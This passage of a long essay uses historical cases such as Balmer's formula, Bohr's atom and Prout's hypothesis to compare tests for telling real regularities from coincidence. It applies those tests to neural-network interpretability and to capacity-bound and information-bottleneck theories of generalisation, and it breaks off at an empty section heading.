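
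### Four lines and one constant

Hydrogen in an electrical discharge emits light at a few sharp wavelengths, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. Anders Ångström had measured the four visible lines very precisely. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), found that he could get all four by multiplying one number, 3645.6, by the fractions 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. If the second and fourth fractions are written as 16/12 and 36/32, the numerators are 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. The formula is therefore

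λ = B·m²/(m² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), B is 3645.6, and m is any whole number from 3 up. The measurements in the table are Ångström's for the first four lines and Hermann Vogel's for the rest.

| m | Fraction | Formula | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | −0.1 |
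| 6 | 9/8 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | +0.1 |
| 7 | 49/45 | 3969.7 | 3969 | +0.7 |
| 8 | 16/15 | 3888.6 | 3887 | +1.6 |
| 9 | 81/77 | 3835.0 | 3834 | +1.0 |
| 10 | 25/24 | 3797.5 | 3795 | +2.5 |
| 11 | 121/117 | 3770.2 | 3769 | +1.2 |

Balmer built the formula on the first four hydrogen lines. It predicted a fifth, but he knew of none, and he thought that either hydrogen did not emit that line under ordinary conditions or the formula did not always apply. Then a colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that Vogel and William Huggins had measured more hydrogen lines, some in the light of white stars. The formula came within 0.1 per cent of all of these, though its values were always slightly too high.

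Even the first four lines were good evidence for Balmer's formula. One line is enough to fix the constant B, which leaves three to test the formula. Suppose Balmer had tried many formulas, each of which placed those three lines at random within 1 per cent of their true wavelengths. The chance that a given formula would place all three within one part in 40,000, as his did, is about one in 64 million. The Titius–Bode rule had more adjustable constants and fitted far less closely.

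Even a match this precise can come from a wrong idea. *A path to Balmer's formula* (Redžić, 2024) describes an earlier attempt by George Johnstone Stoney, who noticed in 1871 that the wavelengths of hydrogen's first, second and fourth visible lines are in the proportion 1/20 : 1/27 : 1/32. He took the lines for the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a single vibration, like those of a string. The proportions are accurate to about 0.003 per cent, and they also follow from Balmer's formula. But the third line would have to be harmonic number 30.24, and harmonics have whole numbers. In 1881, according to the history of mathematics site MacTutor, Arthur Schuster showed that simple harmonic ratios could not account for spectra.

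By the end of 1885, a reasonable person could trust Balmer's formula for the lines it had matched, but had no good reason to believe any explanation of why it worked.

### Balmer's wrong generalisation and Rydberg's right one

Balmer suspected that the 4 in his formula was really 2², and that other whole numbers would give other series of lines. He proposed λ = B·m²/(m² − n²), which gives 8,333 ångströms for n = 3 and m = 4. The correct formula, as Redžić points out, is λ = (B/4)·m²n²/(m² − n²), which gives about 18,750. Friedrich Paschen found the n = 3 series in the infrared in 1908. The two formulas are identical when n = 2, so the nine lines in the table fit both equally well. Balmer knew that nobody had seen any lines for n = 3, and supposed that hydrogen emitted them only at unusual temperatures and pressures.

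The pattern is clearer in terms of 1/λ, the number of waves per unit of length. In 1890 Janne Rydberg proposed a general formula for spectra, which for hydrogen becomes

1/λ = R(1/n² − 1/m²)

R equals 4/B, or about 109,700 per centimetre. *La scala dell'energia* (2016) describes a rival formula from about the same time, Heinrich Kayser and Carl Runge's 1/λ = a + b/m² + c/m⁴ + …, which also had some success. With a = R/4, b = −R and no further terms, it is the same as Balmer's formula, so his series could not show which rival was right either. Rydberg's R was still a fitted number that nobody could explain, and the same is largely true of the exponents in neural scaling laws today.

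### Bohr's derivation

In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, Bohr (1913) supposed that hydrogen's one electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits, and emits no light while it stays in one of them. When it drops to a lower orbit, it emits light whose frequency is the energy lost divided by Planck's constant, h. If the electron has mass mₑ and charge e, removing it from orbit number n takes an energy of 2π²mₑe⁴/(n²h²). A drop from orbit m to orbit n therefore emits light of frequency

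ν = (2π²mₑe⁴/h³)·(1/n² − 1/m²)

This is Rydberg's formula, because the frequency is the speed of light divided by the wavelength. Bohr calculated the factor in front as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, without using any measurement of hydrogen's light. The value measured from the spectrum was 3.290 × 10¹⁵. He attributed the 6 per cent difference to errors in the measured constants. This was reasonable because he had worked out mₑ from e and the ratio e/mₑ, so his result depended on the fifth power of e, and an error of 1 per cent in e would change it by 5 per cent. Modern values of the constants give 3.29 × 10¹⁵.

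Bohr had some freedom in choosing his assumptions. He assumed that an electron captured by a nucleus emits light at half the frequency of its final orbit, and without the factor of one half his constant would have been four times too small. But he also reached the same result by requiring that, for very large orbits, the frequency of the light match the electron's orbital frequency, as in classical physics.

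His formula also gave series for n = 1, 4 and 5 that nobody had observed, and physicists later found them. Laboratories had produced only 12 lines of Balmer's series, while astronomers had recorded 33 in the stars. Bohr attributed the difference to the outer orbits, which are so large that they need a very thin gas. In 1965, radio astronomers detected hydrogen atoms in space with electrons in orbits near number 100 (Kragh, 2013, *The many faces of the Bohr atom*).

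### Helium lines that looked like hydrogen

In 1896 Edward Pickering reported a series of lines in the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis that fitted Balmer's formula if m could also be a half-integer, such as 2.5 or 3.5. Astronomers attributed the lines to hydrogen because of this simple relation. Alfred Fowler produced them in a laboratory in 1912, but only with helium mixed into the hydrogen.

Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which multiplies R by 4:

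4R(1/4² − 1/m²) = R(1/2² − 1/(m/2)²)

Odd values of m give the half-integers. The formula was right, but its neatness had led astronomers to the wrong element.

Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016 rather than 4. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, a simplification that he had stated in his first paper. The electron and the nucleus actually move around their common centre of mass, so mₑ should be replaced by mₑM/(mₑ + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio becomes

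4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163

Bohr made this correction only after he had seen Fowler's figure, so he did not predict the ratio. But he had nothing to adjust, because mechanics fixed the form of the correction and other experiments fixed the masses. The test also depended on accurate measurement. AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model* calculates that Pickering's two sets of wavelengths from 1897 would have given ratios of 4.0010 and 4.0001. The second would have seemed to confirm the uncorrected theory.

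The correction also implied something nobody had yet observed, that every second helium line should lie an ångström or two from a hydrogen line instead of coinciding with it. Physics Forums' *Understanding Bohr's Helium Lines* reports that Paschen photographed these pairs in 1916, at the wavelengths Bohr's theory required. According to Kragh, Harold Urey and his colleagues used the same correction to find deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in 1932.

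When Albert Einstein heard about the helium result in 1913, he said Bohr's theory "must then be right". The evidence for the formula was excellent, but the evidence for the orbits was weaker, and quantum mechanics later discarded them. Bohr's models of atoms with several electrons, in which he arranged the electrons in flat rings, did much worse, and he had given them up by about 1920.

### Prout's whole numbers

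Prout, a London physician, published his hypothesis anonymously in 1815 and 1816. He listed atomic weights relative to hydrogen, set at 1, and every one was a whole number. He suggested that hydrogen might be the "first matter" of the ancients, from which all the other elements are made.

*Elements and Atoms*, Le Moyne College's annotated edition of Prout's papers, shows how he reached some of these numbers. The measured density of hydrogen chloride implied that chlorine was 35.8 times as heavy as hydrogen. Prout raised the density by half a per cent, reasoning that similar experiments had given values slightly too low for other gases, and got 36. Of two published analyses of calcium, he used the one that came closer to a whole number. His own experiments on phosphorus gave a value about two units away from the one he adopted.

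Measurements in 1815 were too imprecise to test Prout's hypothesis. An error of 1 per cent in an atomic weight of 50 is half a unit, and every number is within half a unit of a whole number. The hypothesis was worth testing with better measurements, but there was little reason yet to believe it.

### Chlorine refuses

More accurate measurements weakened the case for Prout's hypothesis. By 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Servais Stas, who had hoped to prove Prout right, had measured chlorine's atomic weight as 35.46. Some chemists had already changed the unit from a whole hydrogen atom to half of one, which allowed a value of 35.5, and then to a quarter. These changes made the hypothesis harder to refute but, according to Le Moyne College, also took it further from the truth. Stas's results did not fit the half unit either. The discrepancies were typically six to eight times as large as the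 differences between his repeated experiments, and he called Prout's law "a pure illusion".

The Genevan chemist Jean Charles de Marignac had found almost the same weights and expected that more careful work would not bring them closer to Prout's. But he thought Stas had gone too far in rejecting the hypothesis. The weights differed from multiples of a half by only 0.056 on average, which he thought too close to be accidental. For random numbers the average would be 0.125, and seven of them would come as close as Stas's weights did about once in 200 tries. That is fairly good evidence that the pattern was not chance, though Stas had picked these elements partly because chemists believed they obeyed the law.

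In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, I. J. Good, the statistician who had found evidence for the Titius–Bode rule, examined a larger sample of 49 atomic weights from a 1960 table. He found that 27 of them lie within 0.1 of a whole number, when chance would give about 10. The odds against so many are roughly 16 million to one. Good warns that rejecting an exact law can lead scientists to ignore an approximate one, and suggests calling such laws "smudged" instead. His other example is the Titius–Bode rule, so his advice can also lead scientists to keep a pattern that is only a coincidence.

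In 1860, a reasonable chemist should have given up Prout's exact law but still wondered why so many atomic weights were nearly whole numbers.

### Two kinds of chlorine

By the 1910s, research on radioactivity had shown that atoms of one element can differ in weight yet be chemically identical. Frederick Soddy called these forms isotopes. Francis Aston then built an instrument that used electric and magnetic fields to bend a beam of charged atoms, so that atoms of different mass struck different places on a photographic plate.

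In *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* (1920), Aston reported that chlorine produced lines at 35 and 37, and none at 35.46. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms are the lighter isotope and the rest are the heavier, so chemists had been measuring an average. Because ordinary chemical methods do not separate isotopes, Stas's samples all contained nearly the same mixture. More careful weighing could only confirm 35.46 and make the case against Prout look stronger.

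Aston also warned that an element with a nearly whole atomic weight might still be a mixture, as silver is. Stas's value of 107.94 for silver was close to Prout's 108, but natural silver consists of roughly equal numbers of atoms of weight 107 and 109, so its apparent support for Prout was a coincidence. Chlorine had seemed to refute Prout, although its atoms follow his rule closely.

### The missing 0.8 per cent

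Aston set oxygen at 16 and found that every atom he had measured except hydrogen had a whole-number weight, to within one part in 1,000. Hydrogen weighed 1.008. Four hydrogen atoms therefore weigh 4.032, but a helium atom weighs 4, about 0.8 per cent less. (Modern measurements give 0.7 per cent.) By Einstein's relation between mass and energy, making helium from hydrogen must release energy equivalent to the lost mass. Separating the parts again would take the same amount, which physicists call the binding energy.

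Arthur Eddington saw in 1920 that this could explain why the Sun shines. According to physics.info's *Binding Energy*, the Sun's hydrogen could in principle power it for about 100 billion years. Eddington's book *The internal constitution of the stars* says that most of the mass is lost in making helium, and that building heavier nuclei changes the mass per particle much less. This is why the weights of atoms other than hydrogen are nearly whole numbers when oxygen is the standard, but not when hydrogen is. Aston later measured the remaining deviations from whole numbers with a better instrument, and they became important evidence about the energy of nuclei.

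Marignac had suggested something similar in 1860, that a group of primordial atoms might not weigh exactly as much as its parts do separately. He attached no importance to the idea, and at the time it could have been used to explain away a discrepancy of any size. It turned out to be right about the small deviations, but chlorine's extra half unit came from its mixture of isotopes.

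## Which tests separated real regularities from false ones

For 45 years after the discovery of Ceres, the Titius–Bode rule looked well confirmed. For about 60 years after Stas weighed chlorine, Prout's hypothesis looked refuted. Later work reversed both verdicts. Across the historical cases, six tests did most to separate real regularities from false ones:

1. **Freedom.** Count everything the theorist could adjust, including exceptions and formulas tried and dropped.
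2. **Null model.** Check that the theory fits the real system better than it fits systems with the same constraints but without the claimed structure.
3. **Prediction.** Derive a consequence that would probably be wrong if the theory were false, and check it against facts that the theorist did not use.
4. **Intervention.** Change part of the system and see whether the rest responds as the theory requires.
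5. **Mechanism.** Derive the theory's constants from a mechanism that has separate evidence behind it.
6. **New domains.** Apply the theory to a different kind of case without fitting it again.

### What simplicity is worth

Freedom matters because a flexible formula fits the errors in the data as well as the pattern. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that puts a price on each parameter. A family of curves gets the score

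log L − k

Here L is the probability of the data according to the family's best-fitting curve, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The score estimates how well the family will predict new data of the same kind. In the simplest cases, an extra parameter raises log L by about a half by fitting noise and makes predictions of new data worse by the same amount, so the correction is 1 per parameter.

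Suppose measurement errors have a typical size of 1. A straight line with two parameters leaves a sum of squared errors of 9, and a parabola with three leaves 8. Apart from a shared constant, log L is minus half that sum. Subtracting the number of parameters gives scores of −4.5 − 2 = −6.5 for the line and −4 − 3 = −7 for the parabola. The line scores higher, although the parabola fits the data better.

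Forster and Sober themselves raised a problem. Someone could take the best-fitting parabola, treat it as a family with one member, and claim that it has no adjustable parameters. Its score would then be −4, which beats both. *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection* replies that weighing fit against simplicity works only among models that one has some reason, independent of the current data, to consider. This also explains why exceptions count as freedom to fit the data, since nobody would have given Mercury its own place in the Titius–Bode rule without knowing where Mercury was.

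Counting the choices a theorist could make to fit the data can still lead us to reject a true idea. Prout corrected one measurement and chose between others to get whole numbers, so his list was poor evidence for his idea, even though the idea was largely right.

A theory that leaves nothing to adjust can also be false. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends explanations of neural networks that are "hard to vary", meaning that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity, and treats this as a sign of truth. But the comma-free code was very hard to vary, and it was wrong. Its rigidity made it easy to refute, which is useful, but no more likely to be true.

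### Null models and severe tests

A null model is needed because some of a theory's fit comes from constraints that all such systems obey, such as the minimum spacing between planets. Choosing the null model takes judgement, and a bad choice can mislead in either direction. Good's null model made the Titius–Bode rule look better supported than it was, while Efron's could have hidden a real law.

One precaution is to try several null models. Hayes and Tremaine repeated their experiment with planets scattered evenly by the square root of distance, which roughly matches the likely density of the disk that formed the planets. Most of their results barely changed.

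The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains the purpose of such comparisons more generally in *Severe Testing* (2025). She argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and would probably have agreed less well had it been false. The severity of the test is the probability of that worse agreement. In her example, 100 readings of water temperature average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150 or lower, the average would come out below 152 at least 98 per cent of the time, so the claim that the water is above 150 degrees passes with a severity of 0.98. The severity is 0.84 for the claim that it is above 151 degrees, and only 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153.

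Mayo also warns against comparing only two hypotheses when there are others. A single white swan is infinitely more probable if 90 per cent of swans are white than if all swans are black, but it hardly tests the figure of 90 per cent. Good's ratio of between 300 and 700 in favour of the Titius–Bode rule had the same weakness. It showed that the rule did better than one kind of random scatter, but other arrangements without a law remained possible.

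Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, objects that no general theory can pass a severe test. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests even though it is false, because Einstein's theory predicts the same results to within the accuracy of those measurements. Mayo answers that scientists test a theory piece by piece, and that only limited parts of it are well supported at any time. The philosopher Larry Laudan, whom Roberts cites, calls this a change of subject.

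Testing a theory piece by piece does suit the historical cases, though. Measurements of the light from hydrogen and helium severely tested Bohr's formula for the wavelengths, but not his claim that electrons move in orbits. Electrons don't in fact have such orbits, and the wavelengths matched the formula anyway.

### What makes a prediction novel

A successful prediction is good evidence because the theorist could not have adjusted the theory to suit the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "predictivism" for the view that evidence counts for more when a theory predicts it than when theorists build the theory around it. Worrall argues in *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) that what matters is how the theory came to fit the evidence, not when the evidence was found.

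His main example is the nineteenth-century wave theory of light, which does not say what wavelength sodium light has. To find out, a physicist can shine the light through two narrow slits a distance d apart. On a screen at distance D, the first bright band beside the central one appears at a distance X from the centre, and the theory implies

λ = d·X/√(X² + D²)

If two slits are 0.1 millimetres apart, the screen is 1 metre away and the bright bands are 5.89 millimetres apart, the wavelength is 589 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). This is excellent evidence for that value to anyone who already accepts the wave theory, but it is no evidence for the theory itself, because a different band spacing would have given a different wavelength. The same wavelength also fixes the pattern from a single slit. If that slit is 0.2 millimetres wide, the first dark band should be 2.9 millimetres from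 the centre. The wavelength can no longer be adjusted to fit the result, so finding the band there would support the wave theory as a whole.

Worrall gives the same full credit to known facts that follow naturally from a theory's basic idea. For centuries before Copernicus, astronomers had seen planets appear to reverse direction, but his system explains this motion without any parameter adjusted specially for it.

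The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that this makes evidence depend on how a scientist reached the theory. If one scientist used a measurement to reach a theory and another guessed the same theory, the measurement would support it only for the one who guessed. Worrall replies that what matters is whether the general theory gives a reason for the value. The wave theory gives no reason for 589, however a scientist arrived at that number. This is a good answer when there is a general theory, but the Titius–Bode rule had none, so judging it requires knowing what its inventors tried.

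The rule's two successes also show how predictions can mislead. Any regular spacing would have predicted Ceres about as well. Rival theories can also make the same correct prediction. Ptolemy's epicycles correctly imply that a planet is closest to the Earth, and so brightest, when it moves backwards, but Copernicus's system implies this too. Worrall found no sign that any follower of Ptolemy had noticed this prediction.

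### Intervention, mechanism and new domains

Because the experimenter decides what changes, an intervention can show whether one thing causes another or both have a common cause, which observation alone often cannot do. For example, a single artificial RNA refuted every comma-free code. Nobody could test Kepler's third law by moving a planet, but since 1957 engineers have been able to choose a satellite's distance from the Earth, and its period follows the law.

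Interventions mislead when a system has backups. A biologist who disables a gene may see no effect because another gene does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem in neural networks, where removing a part that matters may leave the output unchanged because other pathways compensate.

A derivation from a mechanism is strong evidence because measurements made for other purposes fix the constants. Bohr could not adjust the electron's charge to fit hydrogen's spectrum, whereas Kepler chose the planets' densities to make his explanation of the third law work. But Bohr's success made his orbits look better supported than they were. Insisting on a mechanism too early would also have meant rejecting Balmer's formula, which was right.

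A formula that describes only accidental features of one system fails when tested in new domains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken how well a theory fits known observations to a network's performance on its training data, and its success at predicting new ones to performance on a separate test set. That test set may resemble the training data, but the sixth test requires one that deliberately differs from it.

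Testing a law on new cases without fitting it again requires some care, because a sound law can need a different constant. Kepler's third law holds for Jupiter's moons with the same exponent as for the planets, but the constant differs because Jupiter is lighter than the Sun. Newton's derivation lets us predict which number changes and by how much. A sound law can also fail where its conditions don't hold. Stars in the outer parts of a galaxy don't follow Kepler's third law, because much of the galaxy's mass lies far from its centre, but the law still holds for planets.

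### How the cases compare

In the table, a verdict before an arrow is one people could have reached soon after the proposal, and a verdict after the arrow came later. A dash means that nobody had applied the test or could apply it.

| Case | 1. Freedom | 2. Null model | 3. Prediction | 4. Intervention | 5. Mechanism | 6. New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's epicycles (about 150) | mixed | – → fail | pass → fail | – | fail | fail |
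| Kepler's solids (1596) | fail | – → mixed | – → fail | – | fail | – → fail |
| Kepler's third law (1619) | pass | – | – → pass | – → pass | fail → pass | – → pass |
| Titius–Bode rule (1766) | fail | – → fail | pass → fail | – | fail | – → fail |
| Prout's hypothesis (1815) | fail | – → pass | – → fail, then pass | – → pass | fail → pass | – → pass |
| Vortex atoms (1867) | pass → fail | – | – → fail | – → fail | fail | – → fail |
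| Balmer's formula (1885) | pass | – → pass | pass | – → pass | fail → pass | – → mixed |
| Comma-free code (1956) | mixed | – | – → fail | – → fail | fail | – |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Ptolemy adjusted only a few numbers for each planet, but his general method allows any number of circles to be combined. The comma-free code had nothing to adjust, but theorists paid attention only to schemes that gave 20. Balmer's formula gets a mixed result in new domains because Rydberg's version, but not Balmer's own, extended correctly to other series.

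Of the eight ideas, only the three that proved right ever passed the mechanism test, and they passed it late. Newton explained Kepler's third law after 68 years, Bohr explained Balmer's formula after 28, and Prout's hypothesis had no supported mechanism for about a century. None of the eight had one when it was new, so the test could not have helped anyone choose which to pursue.

The easiest test to apply early was how freely a theory could be adjusted to fit the data, but it would have given the wrong answer twice, by favouring vortex atoms and rejecting Prout's hypothesis. Asking for a successful early prediction would have favoured Balmer's formula, but also the Titius–Bode rule. The two tests work better together, since only one of the eight cases, Balmer's formula, clearly passed both at the start.

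These eight cases cannot show how reliable the tests are. Historians remember these theories because their outcomes were striking, and few people write about dull formulas that failed. The tests were also fitted to cases whose results were already known, which is the fault they are meant to detect. They are better supported by the arguments about chance, flexibility and rival explanations, which would hold even if none of these episodes had happened.

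### What is cheap and what is hard with neural networks

Astronomers had only one solar system to study until the 1990s and could not rerun its formation. Null models and interventions are easy in deep learning, because a researcher can retrain the same network from different random weights, scramble any part of it, or delete a unit and measure the effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models, including a fully random network, a network with random weights in a single block, and a network taken from partway through training. A fully random network shows what the architecture and inputs produce without any learning, while a partly trained one can show how early a pattern appears. When the paper compared trained networks with random ones, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank substantially. The paper still calls this comparison a low bar, because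 a pattern that depends on training may have several incompatible explanations.

A network has many places where a pattern can appear by chance. Six planets make only 15 pairs, but a layer with 4,096 units makes 8,386,560, so a coincidence with odds of one in a million for any given pair should turn up about eight times in that layer. Researchers can also try different layers, inputs and ways of measuring a match, and if they report only the best pattern, its apparent odds mean very little.

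A researcher can search one network freely, write down the pattern exactly, and then look for it in a network trained from a new random start. Titius could not do the same with the solar system. Retraining tests whether the pattern was a fluke of one network, but not whether it will appear with other data or another architecture.

### How far the analogy holds

Simon and colleagues take the comparison with physics quite literally. In their account, training moves a network through the space of possible weights as a force moves an object through ordinary space, and the network settles where the loss is low. They hope for a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", that starts from first principles, gives numerical predictions and has stated limits.

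Researchers choose the rule that trains a network, whereas Kepler and Balmer did not know the laws behind their patterns. But researchers cannot calculate the rule's consequences for a large network. Vortex theorists were in a similar position, since the laws of the fluid supposedly fixed everything and nobody could solve the equations. Unlike the perfect fluid, however, the training rule is real, and a computer can run it when nobody can solve it on paper.

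General laws are also harder to establish for neural networks than for hydrogen, because engineers keep changing how they build networks and what data they use. Ordinary hydrogen atoms are identical, and they were the same in 1885 as they are now. Simon and colleagues report that common behaviours have increasingly appeared as the field has converged on best practices. They count this as evidence for a general theory, but it might also mean that people are building more similar networks. Testing deliberately unusual networks would help to distinguish these explanations, although Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small or handcrafted ones.

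Deep learning researchers also risk repeating Kepler's mistake of looking for a law to explain the spacing of the planets' orbits, which was a product of history. Some properties of a network may depend on its random starting weights or on quirks of its training data. Researchers can test the effect of the starting weights by retraining the network from different ones. The effect of the data is harder to test, because nobody has a simple description of the text or images that large networks learn from, so it is often unclear which properties of the data a null model should preserve.

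## Capacity bounds and the information bottleneck: two earlier theories of why networks generalise

Large neural networks often have far more weights than training examples. A model with that many weights would normally be expected to fit the noise in its data and do badly on new examples, yet networks usually do well on them. Statistical learning theory attributes good generalisation to limits on what a method could have fitted. Supporters of the information bottleneck theory held instead that training makes networks discard irrelevant detail. Both theories rest on sound mathematics, but neither has explained how ordinary networks generalise.

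### A guarantee based on capacity

A network's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how to bound this gap using the capacity of the model class, the set of all functions the method could produce. For a neural network, each setting of the weights gives one function in the class.

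Capacity measures how well a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it cannot do this for any four points, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to capacity. The curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because with the right α they can fit any labels on any number of suitably placed points.

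Another version, Rademacher complexity, works like an experiment. Toss a coin to label each training example +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best. It scores 1 if it matches them all and 0 if it matches only half. The average score over many rounds of tosses is the complexity, R. For tasks with two classes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + R + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

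Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the risk we accept that those examples are unrepresentative. The last term allows for that risk and shrinks as n grows. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.018. If the training error is zero and R is 0.05, the test error is at most 6.8 per cent. If R is 1 instead, the bound is 101.8 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

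The bound covers every function in the class at once, so it holds however the learning method chooses among them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe this as a version of Ockham's razor backed by a theorem. The theorem justifies a preference for small classes rather than simple functions, since it applies equally well to a small class of very complicated functions.

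### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in standard sets of photographs with a random one. The photographs then gave no clue to their labels, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. The table shows the results for two versions of Inception, an image-recognition network, trained without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in 10 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes.

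| Photographs | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues kept the same training settings for the random labels, and training took only modestly longer. On CIFAR-10, the network even fit images made of random noise.

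The photographs, network and training method were the same for true and random labels, so a capacity bound that ignores the labels must allow the same generalisation gap for both. With random labels, the gap on CIFAR-10 was about 90 percentage points, so no valid bound of this kind could be lower. With true labels, the gap was only about 14 points, and the bound cannot explain the difference. In the formula above, R is close to 1.

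The theorem is still true. It guarantees a small gap when capacity is low, but does not imply a large gap when capacity is high. Large networks don't meet its condition, much as atoms did not meet the conditions of Helmholtz's theorem about vortices.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, each described by d numbers. The proof first uses d weights to turn each example into a different number. Suppose three examples become 1, 2 and 3, and their labels are 1, 0 and 1. Three hidden units output max(x − 0.5, 0), max(x − 1.5, 0) and max(x − 2.5, 0). At x = 1 only the first is active, with output 0.5, so it needs a weight of 2 to make the total 1. The second must then have a weight of −6 to bring the total at x = 2 to zero, and the third a weight of 10 to make it 1 at x = 3. Each new example adds a unit that outputs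 zero on the earlier examples, so their totals don't change. By this count, about 102,000 weights are enough for CIFAR-10, and the Inception network had 1.65 million. Like Hanson's theorem about epicycles, this result shows that fitting the data perfectly is no evidence that the method has found the right pattern.

### Replies, and what replaced the bounds

The training method used on the true labels also reached functions that fit random labels. This counts against one possible reply, that training reaches only a small part of the model class and so the capacity that matters is much lower. Another possible reply was that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, restrains networks. Regularisation helps, but removing it on CIFAR-10 only lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent.

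A better reply is to use bounds that depend on the trained network. Bounds based on the size of its weights are usually too loose to be useful when the network fits its data perfectly. Some later bounds depend instead on the length of the trained network's description in a code chosen in advance, and these can be informative. They also distinguish learning from memorising, because a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs a description of about 166,000 bits on average, which is too long for a useful bound. However, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, these bounds are tight only if the networks that fit real data have short descriptions, and explaining why they do requires an assumption about the data.

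In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that as a model grows, its test error can fall, rise as the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then fall again. The old advice to avoid a perfect fit applies only to the first fall and rise. A common explanation of the second fall is that a larger model can represent more functions that fit the training data perfectly, and that training tends to choose a simple one.

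Theorists can prove a version of this for linear models. Suppose a model multiplies the inputs 1 and 2 by one weight each and adds the results, and the total must be 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all work. If training starts from (0, 0), every step moves the weights in the proportion 1 to 2, so training ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of any solution. But small weights don't always mean better generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting a model of this type, the overall size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390, while its test error fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

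Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such explanations have a gap, because they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to generalisation, as the old theorems did for the capacity of a class of functions. A function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. Preferring simple functions is therefore a substantial assumption about the world or the data, and calling it Ockham's razor makes it look safer than it is. The objection seems right, though the assumption may well be true of photographs and text.

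In 2026 theorists still use capacity bounds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) says these bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their data perfectly. Simon and colleagues, who expect a scientific theory of deep learning to emerge, put more weight on accurate predictions of average behaviour than on worst-case guarantees.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general way to compress data while keeping the relevant information. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied it to neural networks.

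The theory uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a network has 4,096 equally likely inputs. Identifying one takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. If a layer's activations reveal only which of 64 equal groups the input belongs to, they carry 6 bits about it. For a layer T, I(X;T) is the information about the input X, and I(T;Y) is the information about the correct label Y. An ideal layer minimises

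I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

where β is the number of bits about the input worth keeping for each bit about the label. The ideal layers for all values of β form a curve that no real layer can beat.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to answer a yes-or-no question about 12 binary inputs. They plotted each layer as a point on the "information plane", with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. They calculated both quantities by sorting the hidden units' outputs into 30 equal bins. These units used the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1.

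In the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression, and believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". They attributed compression to the randomness of training, in which each step uses only a sample of the examples. Once the error is small, the steps are mostly noise and the weights drift randomly. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this drift removes details of the input that aren't needed to predict the label.

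The theory also seemed to explain why deep networks train faster, since each layer could start from what the previous one had already compressed. The trained layers lay very close to the ideal curve, and 50 networks with different starting weights followed similar paths. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same phases on a second task, but acknowledged that larger networks still needed testing.

### Where the compression came from

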